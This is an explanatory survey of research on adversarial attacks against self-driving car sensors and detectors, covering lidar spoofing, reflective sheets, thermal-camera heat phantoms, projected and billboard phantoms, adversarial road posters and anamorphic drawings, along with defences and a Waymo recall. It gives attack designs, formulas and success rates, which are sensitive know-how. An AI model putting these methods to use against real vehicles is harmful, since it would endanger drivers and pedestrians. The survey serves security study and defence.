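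Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random. In the example above, a random shift of up to 200 nanoseconds would scatter the false points along 30 metres of road instead of stacking them into a wall. According to Sato and colleagues, this randomisation defeats attacks that create false objects by synchronising with the lidar's pulses. They tested an older lidar because some vehicles may still carry one.

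Some models also have pulse fingerprinting, which helps a lidar recognise its own light. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but the team measured two models and found that they send pulses in pairs and vary the gap between them. The lidar can then reject light that arrives with the wrong gap. A more elaborate code would require more laser light, which could harm people's eyes, and would leave less power for measuring distant objects.

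Manufacturers introduced both features to keep lidars from interfering with one another, not to withstand deliberate attacks. The features protect less well against attacks that hide real objects, because an attacker can flood the receiver with rapid pulses without having to predict anything. When a newer lidar without fingerprinting was mounted on a car travelling at 60 km/h, the flood hid a pedestrian in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away.

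In the laboratory, fingerprinting sharply reduced the flood's effect. On two lidar models, the flood removed at most about 20% of the points in its path. The team then used partial knowledge of each lidar's scan to concentrate the pulses, and removed 96% of the points on one model and all of them on the other. In road tests at 60 km/h, a pedestrian 30 to 40 metres away went undetected in 87% of frames under the improved attack. The detector also missed the pedestrian in 47% of frames with no attack, so its weakness explains part of the apparent success.

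Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, manipulated a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference instead of light, so a code carried by light pulses may not protect against the attack. Comparing lidar and camera data should help against a phantom that appears in only one of them, but Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, designed an attack on both sensors' data at once.

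A real car blocks the laser and leaves a shadow, an area of ground behind it with no lidar points. False points leave no shadow, so Shadow-Catcher, a defence by Hau and colleagues, looks for detected objects without one.

### A gap in the shape of a car

In Shadow Hack, the attacker lays a flat sheet on the road to reflect the lidar's light away from the sensor. The point cloud then has an empty patch where the road surface should be, and some detectors report a car there. No false pulse enters the lidar, so randomised timing and pulse fingerprinting don't help.

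Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, trace the mistake to how people labelled the training data. They examined KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings whose annotators had marked cars even when other objects blocked them from the lidar. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 had no lidar points, and about a tenth had ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels can learn to treat an empty patch of the right shape as evidence of a car.

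To find a shape that worked, the researchers simulated trapezoidal sheets with near and far edges of lengths a and b and an overall length l. They gave each shape a score:

S(a, b, l) = Σᵢ I(C(dᵢ, a, b, l) > τ)

C is the detector's confidence that there is an object on the sheet when the lidar is at distance dᵢ, and τ is the detection threshold. I equals 1 if the confidence exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the number of simulated positions, between 7 and 17 metres from the sheet, at which the detector would report the phantom. This is the same idea as averaging a printed pattern over many views. The best shapes were nearly rectangular, like the gaps that real cars leave.

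The first version, described in *WIP: Shadow Hack* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2024), existed only in simulation and needed a separate calculation for each scene. It fooled the PointPillars detector in every frame on an empty plain and in an average of 58% of frames across ten simulated city scenes, with a range of 4% to 100%. One shape from the 2025 version worked in all five simulated scenes, in most or all frames at distances of 12 to 19 metres.

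For the physical test, the team put a mirrored sheet on a road and placed a stationary lidar at five distances from it. They ran two detectors on 50 frames from each position and recorded the share of frames with a phantom car.

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

Fifty frames from one fixed position are nearly the same measurement repeated, so a rate of 100% is weak evidence of what would happen a metre nearer or farther. The phantom also appeared over a shorter stretch than in the main simulation, where PointPillars reported it continuously from 21 metres down to 11. A car at 60 km/h would cross even those 10 metres in 0.6 seconds. That might be long enough for a tracker to confirm an object, but the car would already be very close, and nobody has shown a vehicle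 braking for one of these sheets.

The choice of detector matters just as much. PointPillars and SECOND-IoU divide the space around the car into columns or small blocks and look for patterns in them, including the empty ones. PointRCNN first decides which individual points belong to an object. A gap contains no points to classify, and PointRCNN never reported a phantom in either version of the study. Kobayashi and colleagues note that carmakers tend to prefer the vulnerable type of detector because it is faster.

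The strongest evidence for their explanation comes from changing the labels. The nuScenes and Lyft datasets label only objects with lidar points, and PointPillars models trained on them did not detect the phantom. When the team relabelled KITTI in a similar way and retrained the detector, the attack became much less effective. Relabelling has a drawback, however, because labels on hidden cars help a system keep track of a vehicle that briefly disappears behind another.

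The researchers also describe the attack as effective against sensor fusion, but this depends on the rule they chose, which accepted an object if either the camera or the lidar detected it. The camera detected nothing on the sheet, but the lidar detected a car, so the system accepted the phantom. A rule that required both sensors to detect the object would have rejected it.

Their defence, BBValidator, slightly raises the bottom of each box the detector draws, to exclude the road surface, and then counts the lidar points left inside. If there are too few, it discards the detection. With suitable settings, it removed the phantom from all 111 frames in which the attack had succeeded. On ordinary KITTI data, the detector scored about 77.29 on a standard accuracy measure, and the defence changed that score by no more than 0.013 points.

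The filter can still reject a real car that is mostly hidden, because such a car also has few points. A stricter setting sometimes made the lidar software drop actual vehicles, though the camera still detected them in those tests. BBValidator rejects shadows without objects, so it complements Shadow-Catcher, which rejects objects without shadows.

Weather and traffic also limit the attack. Rain leaves droplets that spoil the mirror effect, wind can move the sheet, and passing vehicles can bend it. But drivers might mistake the sheet for a puddle and leave it alone.

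### Sound and heat

An attacker can disturb a camera's hardware without changing the scene. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to disrupt the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser. The stabiliser then corrects for shaking that never happened, which blurs the picture. The blur can cause several kinds of detection error, including the detection of an object that is not there. A lidar would not record this phantom, because it exists only in the camera image.

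Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, which makes people easier to detect at night or in fog. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies including Zoox and Nuro have built these cameras into their vehicles. The study found that a heat source can create phantom pedestrians in two ways and hide real ones in a third.

The first phantom comes from calibration. The pixels of a thermal camera drift with temperature, so every few minutes the camera calculates a correction for each one. If something hot fills part of the view during calibration, the camera treats some of the object's heat as drift. It keeps subtracting that heat after the object has gone, which leaves a dark shape in the image until the next calibration. When the researchers used a heat source with a human outline, detectors identified the leftover shape as a pedestrian.

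The shape develops gradually. Bhupathiraju and colleagues model the process as a moving average:

Iₜ = ω · I_new + (1 − ω) · Iₜ₋₁

Iₜ is a pixel's value after the latest update, Iₜ₋₁ is its previous value, and I_new is its value in the new image. For one camera, the weight ω was about 0.2, so 0.8ⁿ of the change remains after n updates. The change is about half complete after three updates and 99.9% complete after 31. The team measured about 31 seconds for the same process, or roughly one update a second. A car could therefore have driven away from the heat source before the phantom became strong enough to detect.

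In road tests, the team mounted three affected cameras on a car and drove 500 metres at 40 km/h. Each of three detectors reported a phantom pedestrian in at least 91.8% of images from the first camera, 83.6% from the second and 55.1% from the third. The detectors did not control the car.

Such a phantom should also move differently from a real pedestrian, because it is attached to particular pixels and not to a place on the road. A pedestrian grows in the image as the car approaches, but the phantom would stay the same size and appear to keep pace with the car. A tracker could easily confirm it as an object because it appears in the same place in every frame. A planner might be able to reject it by comparing its motion with a person's, but the study did not test a planner.

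The heat source also had to be very close to the camera to create the phantom. It was 50 centimetres from two of the cameras, much nearer than the car ahead would normally be in a queue at a traffic light. It was 3 metres from the third, which produced the lowest detection rate, and had to stay in view for a minute or more. Direct sunlight can distort the calibration in the same way, so phantoms may also occur without an attacker.

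The second phantom is a reflection inside the lens, which appears on the opposite side of the image from the heat source. Thermal lenses preserve the outline of the source, so a human-shaped heater produces a human-shaped ghost, whereas such reflections in an ordinary camera take the shape of the lens opening. In a test on a small robot vehicle moving at 2.5 km/h, the three detectors reported a pedestrian in 24%, 28% and 76% of images. The heat source was never more than 2.5 metres away, so the test provides little evidence about normal driving.

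A flaw in how thermal cameras adjust contrast can hide pedestrians. A very hot object widens the range of temperatures in the image so much that a person's warmth hardly stands out. At 40 km/h, all three detectors missed a real pedestrian in every image from one of the cameras.

Adding a visible-light camera did not reliably remove the phantoms. The team took recorded pairs of thermal and visible-light images and inserted phantoms into only the thermal ones. One fusion model detected calibration phantoms in up to 56.4% of pairs and lens ghosts in up to 98.0%. For the other model, the figures were up to 69.7% and 91.1%. The researchers suggest that one of the models prioritizes thermal features on the assumption that the visible-light camera will be of little use in the dark.

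They also designed software that recognises and suppresses the false shapes, and it worked in all their outdoor scenarios. It has to run inside the camera's own processing, so carmakers depend on camera manufacturers to adopt it. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) says the team discloses its findings to manufacturers but does not expect to hear back.

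### Stripes that bring a car closer

Stereo cameras can misplace a real object without any false signal. The software finds the same detail in the left and right images and measures the disparity d, the number of pixels by which its position differs between them. The distance is

Z = fB / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the cameras. Nearby objects have a large disparity and distant ones a small one. With an invented focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a car 15 metres ahead has a disparity of 20 pixels.

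The difficulty is to find the right match. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the software as choosing the disparity with the lowest matching cost C. On a pattern that repeats every s pixels, several choices look almost equally good:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), for any whole number n

If stripes on the back of that car repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 10, 20 and 30 pixels can all seem to fit. A disparity of 10 pixels would put the stripes 30 metres away, while 30 pixels would put them 10 metres away. The software correctly detects a surface ahead but may choose the wrong distance.

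Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled test site, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The perception system behind the vehicle registered part of it as closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The attack makes a real object appear closer rather than creating a false one, but the effect on the car behind can be the same as that of a phantom between the two vehicles.

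The announcement, published in September 2026, says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but it gives no success rates, speeds or distances. *DepthVanish* found that plain repetition within a small patch hardly worked, and a surface 7 metres away was still estimated to be 7.1 metres away. It concluded that a patch needs a more carefully structured design. The two findings are compatible if placement and design matter more than the presence of stripes.

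Light can also make a stereo camera detect an object that isn't there, rather than misjudge the position of a real one. *DoubleStar* (2021) shone two beams of light at the camera, and the software wrongly matched the glare from one beam in the left image with the glare from the other in the right. The false match made an obstacle appear close to the camera, although the projectors were 9 metres away.

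Striped patterns may be the more common problem on real roads, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The University of Florida team therefore changed the traditional matching software to recognise repeating patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match. It also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns.

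## Projected, displayed and printed pictures taken for real objects, 2019–2026

An ordinary picture can create a phantom object if the driving system acts on what the camera detects without checking that it is solid. Unlike most of the attacks described so far, this requires no calculated pattern or understanding of how a sensor measures distance. Since 2019, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel have tested such pictures on commercial driver-assistance systems, using a projector, a television screen and a printed advertisement. Other teams have since designed pictures to lie flat on the road, but have tested them only on detectors.

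### Speed limits from a projector

The Israeli work began with the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that owners can add to a car. It can warn the driver but cannot steer or brake, which puts it at Level 0 on the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) fitted one to a Renault, projected speed-limit signs onto a screen and drove towards the screen at about 25 km/h.

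The device recognised the signs in every colour scheme tested, including black and white. It recognised none of the seven signs with the wrong outline, such as a triangle or a star. When shown speed limits that appear on no real sign, it ignored 27 and 43 but displayed 69 as 60, 88 as 80 and 190 as 110. The limits it displayed were similar to those on the signs, but not always the closest in value. It could have shown 70 for 69, for example, since it displayed 71 as 70.

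The team also flew the projector on a drone and cast a sign as the car drove through a town. The device displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. In separate tests, projected signs could work at any hour but worked most reliably in the evening and at night. The only effect in all these tests was a wrong number on a display, which the driver could ignore.

### A person made of light

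In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) also tested a car that could brake by itself, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. The car had cameras, a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. The team began with Tesla's hardware version 2.5 (HW 2.5) and later used its successor, HW 3.

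In the best-documented test, the researchers projected a picture of a person onto a closed road and drove the HW 2.5 car towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car detected a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). WIRED reported in *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* (2020) that a Tesla stopped for a phantom pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. The researchers reported a slowdown of 4 mph in this test and gave no time limit for the projection.

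That slowdown is small, but it shows a phantom passing through every stage from the camera to the brakes of a production car. None of the sticker or lidar experiments described earlier had shown this. The slowdown is much weaker evidence that a car would brake hard enough to be hit from behind.

The team also projected lane lines, which made the Tesla swerve. On the project's website, Nassi and colleagues show that the car registered a projected picture of a car as a real one. When they projected a speed-limit sign onto a tree, the Mobileye device in the Renault displayed the false limit. WIRED notes that the projections worked at night, when they were visible. Ars Technica's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot* points out that some of these techniques could also confuse human drivers.

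### How long the picture has to last

A driver may notice a person projected onto the road for several seconds, so the researchers measured how briefly a picture could appear and still be detected. They put a screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla and projected videos of a stop sign at 24 frames a second. Each sign lasted one frame (about 42 milliseconds) in the first video, two frames in the next, and so on up to a full second. The team counted the share of appearances, not frames, in which the car detected the sign. It detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or about ten frames.

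This design gives few trials at each duration. A ten-frame sign can start at only 15 points in a 24-frame second, so the video for that duration contained 15 signs. If the car's true detection rate were 82%, it would still detect all 15 about one time in 20. The threshold is therefore approximate, unless the team played each video several times.

Published summaries give different exposure times because they refer to different devices and tests. The last column of the table shows how far a car travels during each exposure at 60 km/h (16.7 metres a second).

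| Exposure | What the figure refers to | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Shortest projected speed-limit sign that worked on the Mobileye 630 PRO in 2019 | 1.7 m |
| 125 ms | Brief picture that fooled the Mobileye 630 in the 2020 experiments | 2.1 m |
| 416 ms | Duration above which the Tesla Model X detected every projected stop sign | 6.9 m |
| 500 ms | Stop sign in the billboard test with a Tesla Model X (HW 3) | 8.3 m |

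The summary on the website of Nassi and colleagues says that the Tesla stopped for a stop sign lasting 125 milliseconds, but that figure probably belongs to the Mobileye. The team's published descriptions of the Tesla test give 500 milliseconds. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*, quotes WIRED's report that images lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and images lasting an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) fooled the Mobileye. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* also gives about 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye.

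Carmakers could make their systems wait longer before accepting a sign, but the cars would then respond later to real signs. At 60 km/h, a car that waited one second instead of 0.42 seconds would travel almost 10 metres further before responding. An attacker could also display the picture for longer, though drivers would be more likely to notice it.

### A stop sign in an advertisement

A projector has to be near the road, but a hacker might be able to change the picture on an internet-connected billboard from anywhere. *Demo*, a short 2021 paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes a test of this idea. The researchers added a stop sign to half a second of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube. They played the video on a 42-inch television on a campus road to avoid hacking a real billboard.

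The Tesla approached on Autopilot, detected the stop sign in the upper left corner of the screen, and stopped in the middle of the road. The team had also written software to find where in a video frame people would be least likely to notice an added sign.

The test shows that a brief picture on a screen can stop a car, but it was an easy version of the attack. The television stood in the middle of the road, whereas a billboard usually stands beside the road, farther from the car and at an angle. The researchers report a successful run but not how many times they tried. They also give the sign's duration as both nine frames and 500 milliseconds. The two figures agree only if the video ran at 18 frames a second. At the more usual 24, nine frames would last 375 milliseconds.

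### Why an ordinary picture is enough

The patterned stop-sign stickers required a search for a pattern that exploits the model's weaknesses, but a picture of a person does not. Detectors learn from labelled images which outlines, textures and colours go with "person", and a good picture reproduces them. The training images include many real people but usually no projections labelled as fakes, so training doesn't teach the model to tell them apart.

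In a sense the detector is correct, because the picture does show a person. The error comes when the rest of the system treats that person as a solid body on the road. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know anything about the model, and a defence that checks the image for strange patterns won't find any.

The Tesla's radar and ultrasonic sensors could in principle have shown that the projection was not a solid object. Nassi and colleagues believe the car braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which it acts on a camera detection even when no other sensor confirms it. Such a policy would be reasonable, because failing to brake for a real pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a projected one.

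This is a hypothesis, because the team observed the car's behavior but not how its software weighted the data from each sensor. Another possible explanation is that the software gave little weight to the missing radar echo. Driver-assistance systems of that period often disregarded echoes from stationary objects, because bridges and roadside metal produce so many of them. With a stop sign or a lane line, the sensors may not disagree at all, since radar and ultrasonic sensors cannot read signs or lane markings.

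### What the companies replied

The team sent its findings to both companies. Mobileye replied, "There was no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest." It said the system had recorded an image of a road sign and that this was good enough. Tesla declined to comment on how a car behaves after someone has manually changed its internal configuration, apparently referring to an experimental stop-sign feature that the researchers had switched on.

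According to WIRED, Tesla added in October 2020 that Autopilot is "intended for use only with a fully attentive driver" who is ready to take over. The researchers replied that people use it very differently in practice. Neither company responded to WIRED's own request for comment.

Mobileye's answer is defensible for a device that only displays speed limits, because the driver can tell that the sign is on a tree, but it would be inadequate for a car that sets its own speed from the signs it detects. Tesla's objection matters for the billboard test, because a customer's car without the experimental feature might not have stopped. But a stop-sign feature does not explain why the car braked for a projected pedestrian. An attentive driver can override unnecessary braking only after it has started.

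### Checking whether a sign is real

The researchers also proposed a defence called GhostBusters, which examines each detected road sign using only the camera. It has four small neural networks, each with a different input:

- **Light:** the brightness of each pixel. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
- **Context:** the area around the sign, with the sign itself masked out. The network estimates whether a road sign belongs there, for example on a post rather than in the sky.
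- **Surface:** the cropped sign in full colour. Bricks or leaves may be visible through a projection.
- **Depth:** the apparent motion of the scene between frames. As the car moves, nearby things shift across the image more than distant ones, while everything in a flat picture shifts together with the surface behind it.

A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision using the internal activations of all four networks instead of a vote. These activations contain more information than four yes-or-no answers would, so the combiner can take account of a slight oddity in the surface when the location is also unusual.

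The team collected images by filming city streets at night and driving past signs projected onto nine surfaces. It trained the light, surface and depth networks on 20,432 of these images and kept 5,108 for testing. It trained the context network on a separate set of road scenes with the centre masked out.

In this test, a false positive is a real sign that GhostBusters wrongly rejects as a phantom. According to *Phantom of the ADAS*, the four-network version caught 99.4% of phantoms with a false positive rate of zero. A single network trained for comparison caught 97.6% at the same false positive rate. An earlier version of GhostBusters without the depth network also caught 97.6%, but it rejected 2% of real objects. Summaries that quote 97.6% and 2% together describe this earlier version.

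The team got zero false positives partly because it set the decision threshold to produce none. The test was also too small to rule out an error rate that would matter on the road. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, a system that wrongly rejects one real sign in 1,700 would have about a 5% chance of passing without a mistake. A car using that system and passing 200 signs a day would ignore a real one every eight or nine days on average.

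Projected signs fooled seven existing road-sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time. Adding GhostBusters cut that rate to less than 1% on average. It checked each sign in 1.2 milliseconds, fast enough for a moving car. The team also tested it against eight methods of generating adversarial examples, and its four networks together resisted them much better than any one of them did alone.

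These results are for road signs projected at night. GhostBusters did not check pedestrians, although the Tesla had braked for a phantom pedestrian. It might also reject the electronic speed-limit signs on some motorways, which emit light like a projection, unless its training included them. A printed sign would be harder to detect, because it reflects daylight normally and can have a smooth surface. Other researchers have since proposed phantom detectors, including PhaDe and DeGhost in 2024.

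### A lottery number read as a speed limit

Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, tested a printed lottery advertisement on the Mobileye 630 PRO. They chose the advertisement because its winning numbers resembled speed-limit signs. They changed one number from 35 to 30 because the device recognises a 30 km/h sign but not a 35 km/h one. They then attached the printed advertisement to the back of a car and followed the car through a closed car park.

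The device displayed a speed limit of 30 km/h, the result of an attack that altered the advertisement. In another run it displayed 50, a number already in the original advertisement, so this was a natural confusion that might have happened without the alteration.

The researchers suggest that a criminal could alter an advertisement by breaking into a printing company's computer, without going near the road. They also say the attack could make cars slow down or speed up. In the test, only the display changed, and they do not report how often it failed to change.

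The researchers also show examples of ordinary detectors drawing "person" boxes around people pictured in billboard and bus advertisements. An advertisement on a bus has stopped a driverless car, so this error can make a car brake even without an attacker.

### Posters that resemble the road

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, returned to optimised patterns, but printed them on posters that lie flat on the road. They targeted camera-only 3D detectors, which estimate the position, size and direction of each object around the car. The group's earlier poster, AdvPoster, had a conspicuous abstract pattern. Their new method, AdvRoad, produces posters that look like road surface but make the detector report a vehicle.

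A network called the generator turns a list of random numbers into a poster. Another network compares the poster with more than 2,000 drone photographs of real road surface and estimates whether it is genuine. The generator learns to reduce a combined loss:

L = L_style + λ · J(F(R(x, G(n), t)), y*)

- L_style falls as the poster becomes harder to distinguish from real road.
- G(n) is the poster that the generator makes from the random numbers n.
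- R(x, G(n), t) is the driving image x with the poster drawn in perspective at position t.
- F is the detector, and y* is the false vehicle that it should report.
- J measures how far the detector's output is from y*.
- λ sets how much fooling the detector counts relative to looking like road.

Training covers many scenes and positions, as in the work on printed stop signs. A second stage leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts n to make the poster more effective in one scene.

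In the main test, the team digitally inserted posters into 1,000 images from the nuScenes driving dataset, at two positions in each image, 7 to 10 metres from the car. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The team tested three detectors, each with two networks for processing the images. They also tried a flat photograph of a real vehicle.

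| Detector and image network | No poster | Vehicle photograph | AdvRoad | AdvPoster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 1.2% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 91.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 1.2% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 92.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 82.6% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 83.9% |

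The photograph, which was not optimised, fooled one version of BEVDet4D almost as often as AdvRoad did. It rarely fooled BEVFormer with ResNet50, so how well a detector resists an ordinary picture depends strongly on its design. Comparing AdvRoad with AdvPoster shows how much success the attackers gave up to make AdvRoad less noticeable.

The AdvRoad rates probably overstate the danger to a moving car. They include detections with confidence scores as low as 0.1, and a car might require a higher score before responding. They also depend on adapting the poster to each scene, whereas a printed poster stays the same as the car approaches. Without that adaptation, the success rate on BEVDet with ResNet50 dropped from 62.6% to 23.4%.

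An attacker would also need to know which detector the car used. When Wang and colleagues designed posters using one detector and tested them on another, the success rate was 25.5% for one pair of closely related detectors but 2.4% in the worst case.

For the physical test, the team printed one poster and trained a detector for its own camera. The detector did not control a car. It reported a phantom vehicle in 49.4% of 344 trials in sunlight, 28.3% of 276 in shade and 19.5% of 292 indoors. Wrinkling the poster or covering part of it had a modest effect, with rates of 40.2% and 43.8% respectively.

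If each trial were an independent video frame, the hypothetical tracker from the first section, which needs 4 detections in 5 frames, would confirm the phantom in about 18% of five-frame windows in sunlight and 0.6% indoors. A car at 60 km/h would also cross the tested zone between 10 and 7 metres in 0.18 seconds, slightly less than the 0.2 seconds a typical tracker needs to confirm an object.

Retraining the detector on AdvPoster reduced that poster's success rate to less than 2%. With the same defence, AdvRoad still succeeded about 20% of the time, because its generator can keep producing posters that the detector was not trained on. The researchers did not test the posters in rain or darkness and expect them to work poorly in both. They suggest projecting the pattern at night, and a 2026 experiment used a projector on a small vehicle.

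### Drawings that seem to stand up

Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, use anamorphic art, the technique behind pavement drawings that look solid from one particular spot. To design one, imagine an object standing on the road and draw a straight line from the camera over its top. The drawing has to reach the point where that line meets the ground. If the camera is at height H and the object has height h, width w and distance d, similar triangles give the drawing's length and the width of its far edge:

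length = d · h / (H − h)

far width = w · H / (H − h)

In a hypothetical example, a camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and a drawing on the ground imitates an object 8 metres away that is 1 metre tall and 1.8 metres wide. The drawing would be 16 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at the far end, which is wider than an ordinary lane. Its length grows without limit as the object's height approaches the camera's height, so a drawing on flat ground cannot imitate a full-size standing adult for a camera 1.5 metres above the road.

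PHANTOM's results come from simulation, although the paper presents it as a physical attack. Shuvo and Hossain made drawings from photographs of cars and used one detector, YOLOv2, to select the most promising. They then placed the drawings on roads in the driving simulator CARLA and tested four other detectors without using their internal workings.

A frame counted as a success if the drawing fooled the detector with a score above 80%. The success rate reached 100% when the car was 8 metres away for Faster R-CNN, 7 metres for YOLOv5 and SSD, and 6 metres for RetinaNet. Averaged over the approach from 9 to 3 metres, it was 71% for Faster R-CNN, 54% for SSD, 52% for YOLOv5 and 27% for RetinaNet. Rain lowered the Faster R-CNN average to 56%, and at night it was 63%. The "over 90%" in the paper's summary applies only to the best conditions.

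The researchers say the drawings look like ordinary road markings to people. This is doubtful for the driver, whose eyes are close to a windscreen camera. A drawing that looks solid from the camera's position should look nearly solid from the driver's seat.

At 30 to 40 mph, a car reaches a phantom that appears 8 metres ahead in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. Shuvo and Hossain argue that this would force the car to brake hard and risk a collision from behind. However, the short time makes it harder for the car to confirm the object and respond before passing it. Their attack tests measured detections, so they do not show whether the car would brake.

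A separate simulation assumed that the deceived car would brake and send emergency messages to nearby vehicles. The extra messages congested the network, and the worst-case age of the safety information that vehicles received rose from 170 to 287 milliseconds with 60 vehicles and to 321 with 120. Shuvo and Hossain acknowledge that lidar or radar could check whether the object is three-dimensional, but that adding either makes a car more expensive and complex.

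## Gestures, clothing, gravestones and posters, 2018–2026

A raised hand needs no equipment, so if a car could mistake a gesture for an animal, anyone at the roadside could create a phantom object by accident. By contrast, projecting a pedestrian requires a projector, and designing a poster that fools a 3D detector requires a trained neural network.

A self-driving car could plausibly mistake a hand gesture for an animal, but there seems to be no first-hand report of this from a driver, researcher or company. The lack of a report doesn't prove that it has never happened, because a short video on social media would be easy to miss and companies publish few of their own detection errors.

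Cars do respond to hands in other ways. Several different outcomes can look the same to a bystander, who in each case sees a person raise their hands and a car slow down.

| Outcome | What the software registers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car reads the gesture correctly | A person signalling "stop" | Waymo's description of its system; owners' videos of Teslas |
| The car obeys someone without authority | A person signalling, treated as an official directing traffic | A question that journalists have raised, with no known test |
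| The car gives the person the wrong class | One object, labelled as an animal | The reverse error, in which a car displayed bison as people |
| An extra object appears beside the person | A person and an animal | No known case involving hands |

If the software recognizes a gesturing person as a person, it has detected a real object, even if it also reads or obeys the gesture. A phantom animal appears only if the software reclassifies the person as an animal or detects an animal in addition to the person.

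### How a car reads a raised hand

Waymo's blog post *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022) explains how the company's robotaxis tell whether a person is standing, sitting or waving, which a detector's box around the person doesn't show. They use key points, a small set of positions that mostly correspond to body joints. Neural networks locate the joints in three dimensions, using data from sensors including the car's lidars. The software can then estimate which way the head and body are facing and what the arms are doing, which helps it predict the person's next move. The direction of the head often indicates where someone intends to go, while the direction of the body shows where they are already heading.

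Suppose the software finds a wrist above a shoulder, with the forearm upright. The person may be signalling "stop" if the wrist stays still for a second, or waving the car on if it sweeps repeatedly to one side. A single frame could look the same in both cases, so the software has to follow the joints over time, much as a tracker follows boxes.

Waymo says its cars can also detect gestures, including the hand signals of cyclists and traffic controllers, directly from camera images or lidar points, but that key points make detection earlier and more accurate. It gives no error rates to support these claims.

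Key points should help the software correctly classify the person with antler-like hands, because hands connect to wrists, elbows and shoulders, and a deer's antlers do not. But this helps only if the software uses the joints to check the object's class. If it looks for joints only inside boxes that the detector has already labelled "person", a wrong label would prevent the check. Waymo does not describe the order of these steps.

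The company also says that key points help its cars recognise a partly hidden person from just a leg or an arm, which is useful when someone steps out from behind a parked van. But software that infers a whole person from an arm has less evidence to work with, so an arm-like object might mislead it.

An earlier paper, *GLADAS* (2019), presented a simulator for training and testing systems that recognise pedestrians' hand gestures. It argued that developers had put little effort into making automated cars understand people on the road.

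The public evidence about Tesla comes mostly from owners using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system like Autopilot. In April 2024, one owner posted tests of whether FSD version 12.3.3 reacted to hand waves. *Capturing human intent in self-driving vehicles* (2024), a post on a personal blog, describes the result as inconclusive.

Tesla added gesture recognition to FSD in 2025, with version 14.2, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 recognizes the hand gestures of the police officer*. The enthusiast site describes an owner's video in which a Tesla approached a police car and a large fallen branch. An officer held up a hand, and the Tesla stopped at a distance, waited until the officer waved it on, then drove around the police car.

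The stop is weak evidence that the car responded to the officer's gestures, because a car should stop behind a parked vehicle and a branch whether or not anyone raises a hand. The timing of its restart is more informative, but it happened only once. A test would require repeating the scene with the officer standing still, and then with the officer waving at different moments. Tesla Oracle also credits Tesla as the only company to have achieved such gesture recognition, although in 2022 Waymo had described detecting traffic controllers' signals.

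### How long an instruction lasts

A self-driving car can interpret a gesture correctly but then fail to retain the instruction. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over this problem with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer who then temporarily went out of its view.

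AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that on 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* adds that the car had first come to a complete halt at the stop line.

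The recall covered 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes this as apparently the entire fleet. Waymo finished sending out a software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall papers.

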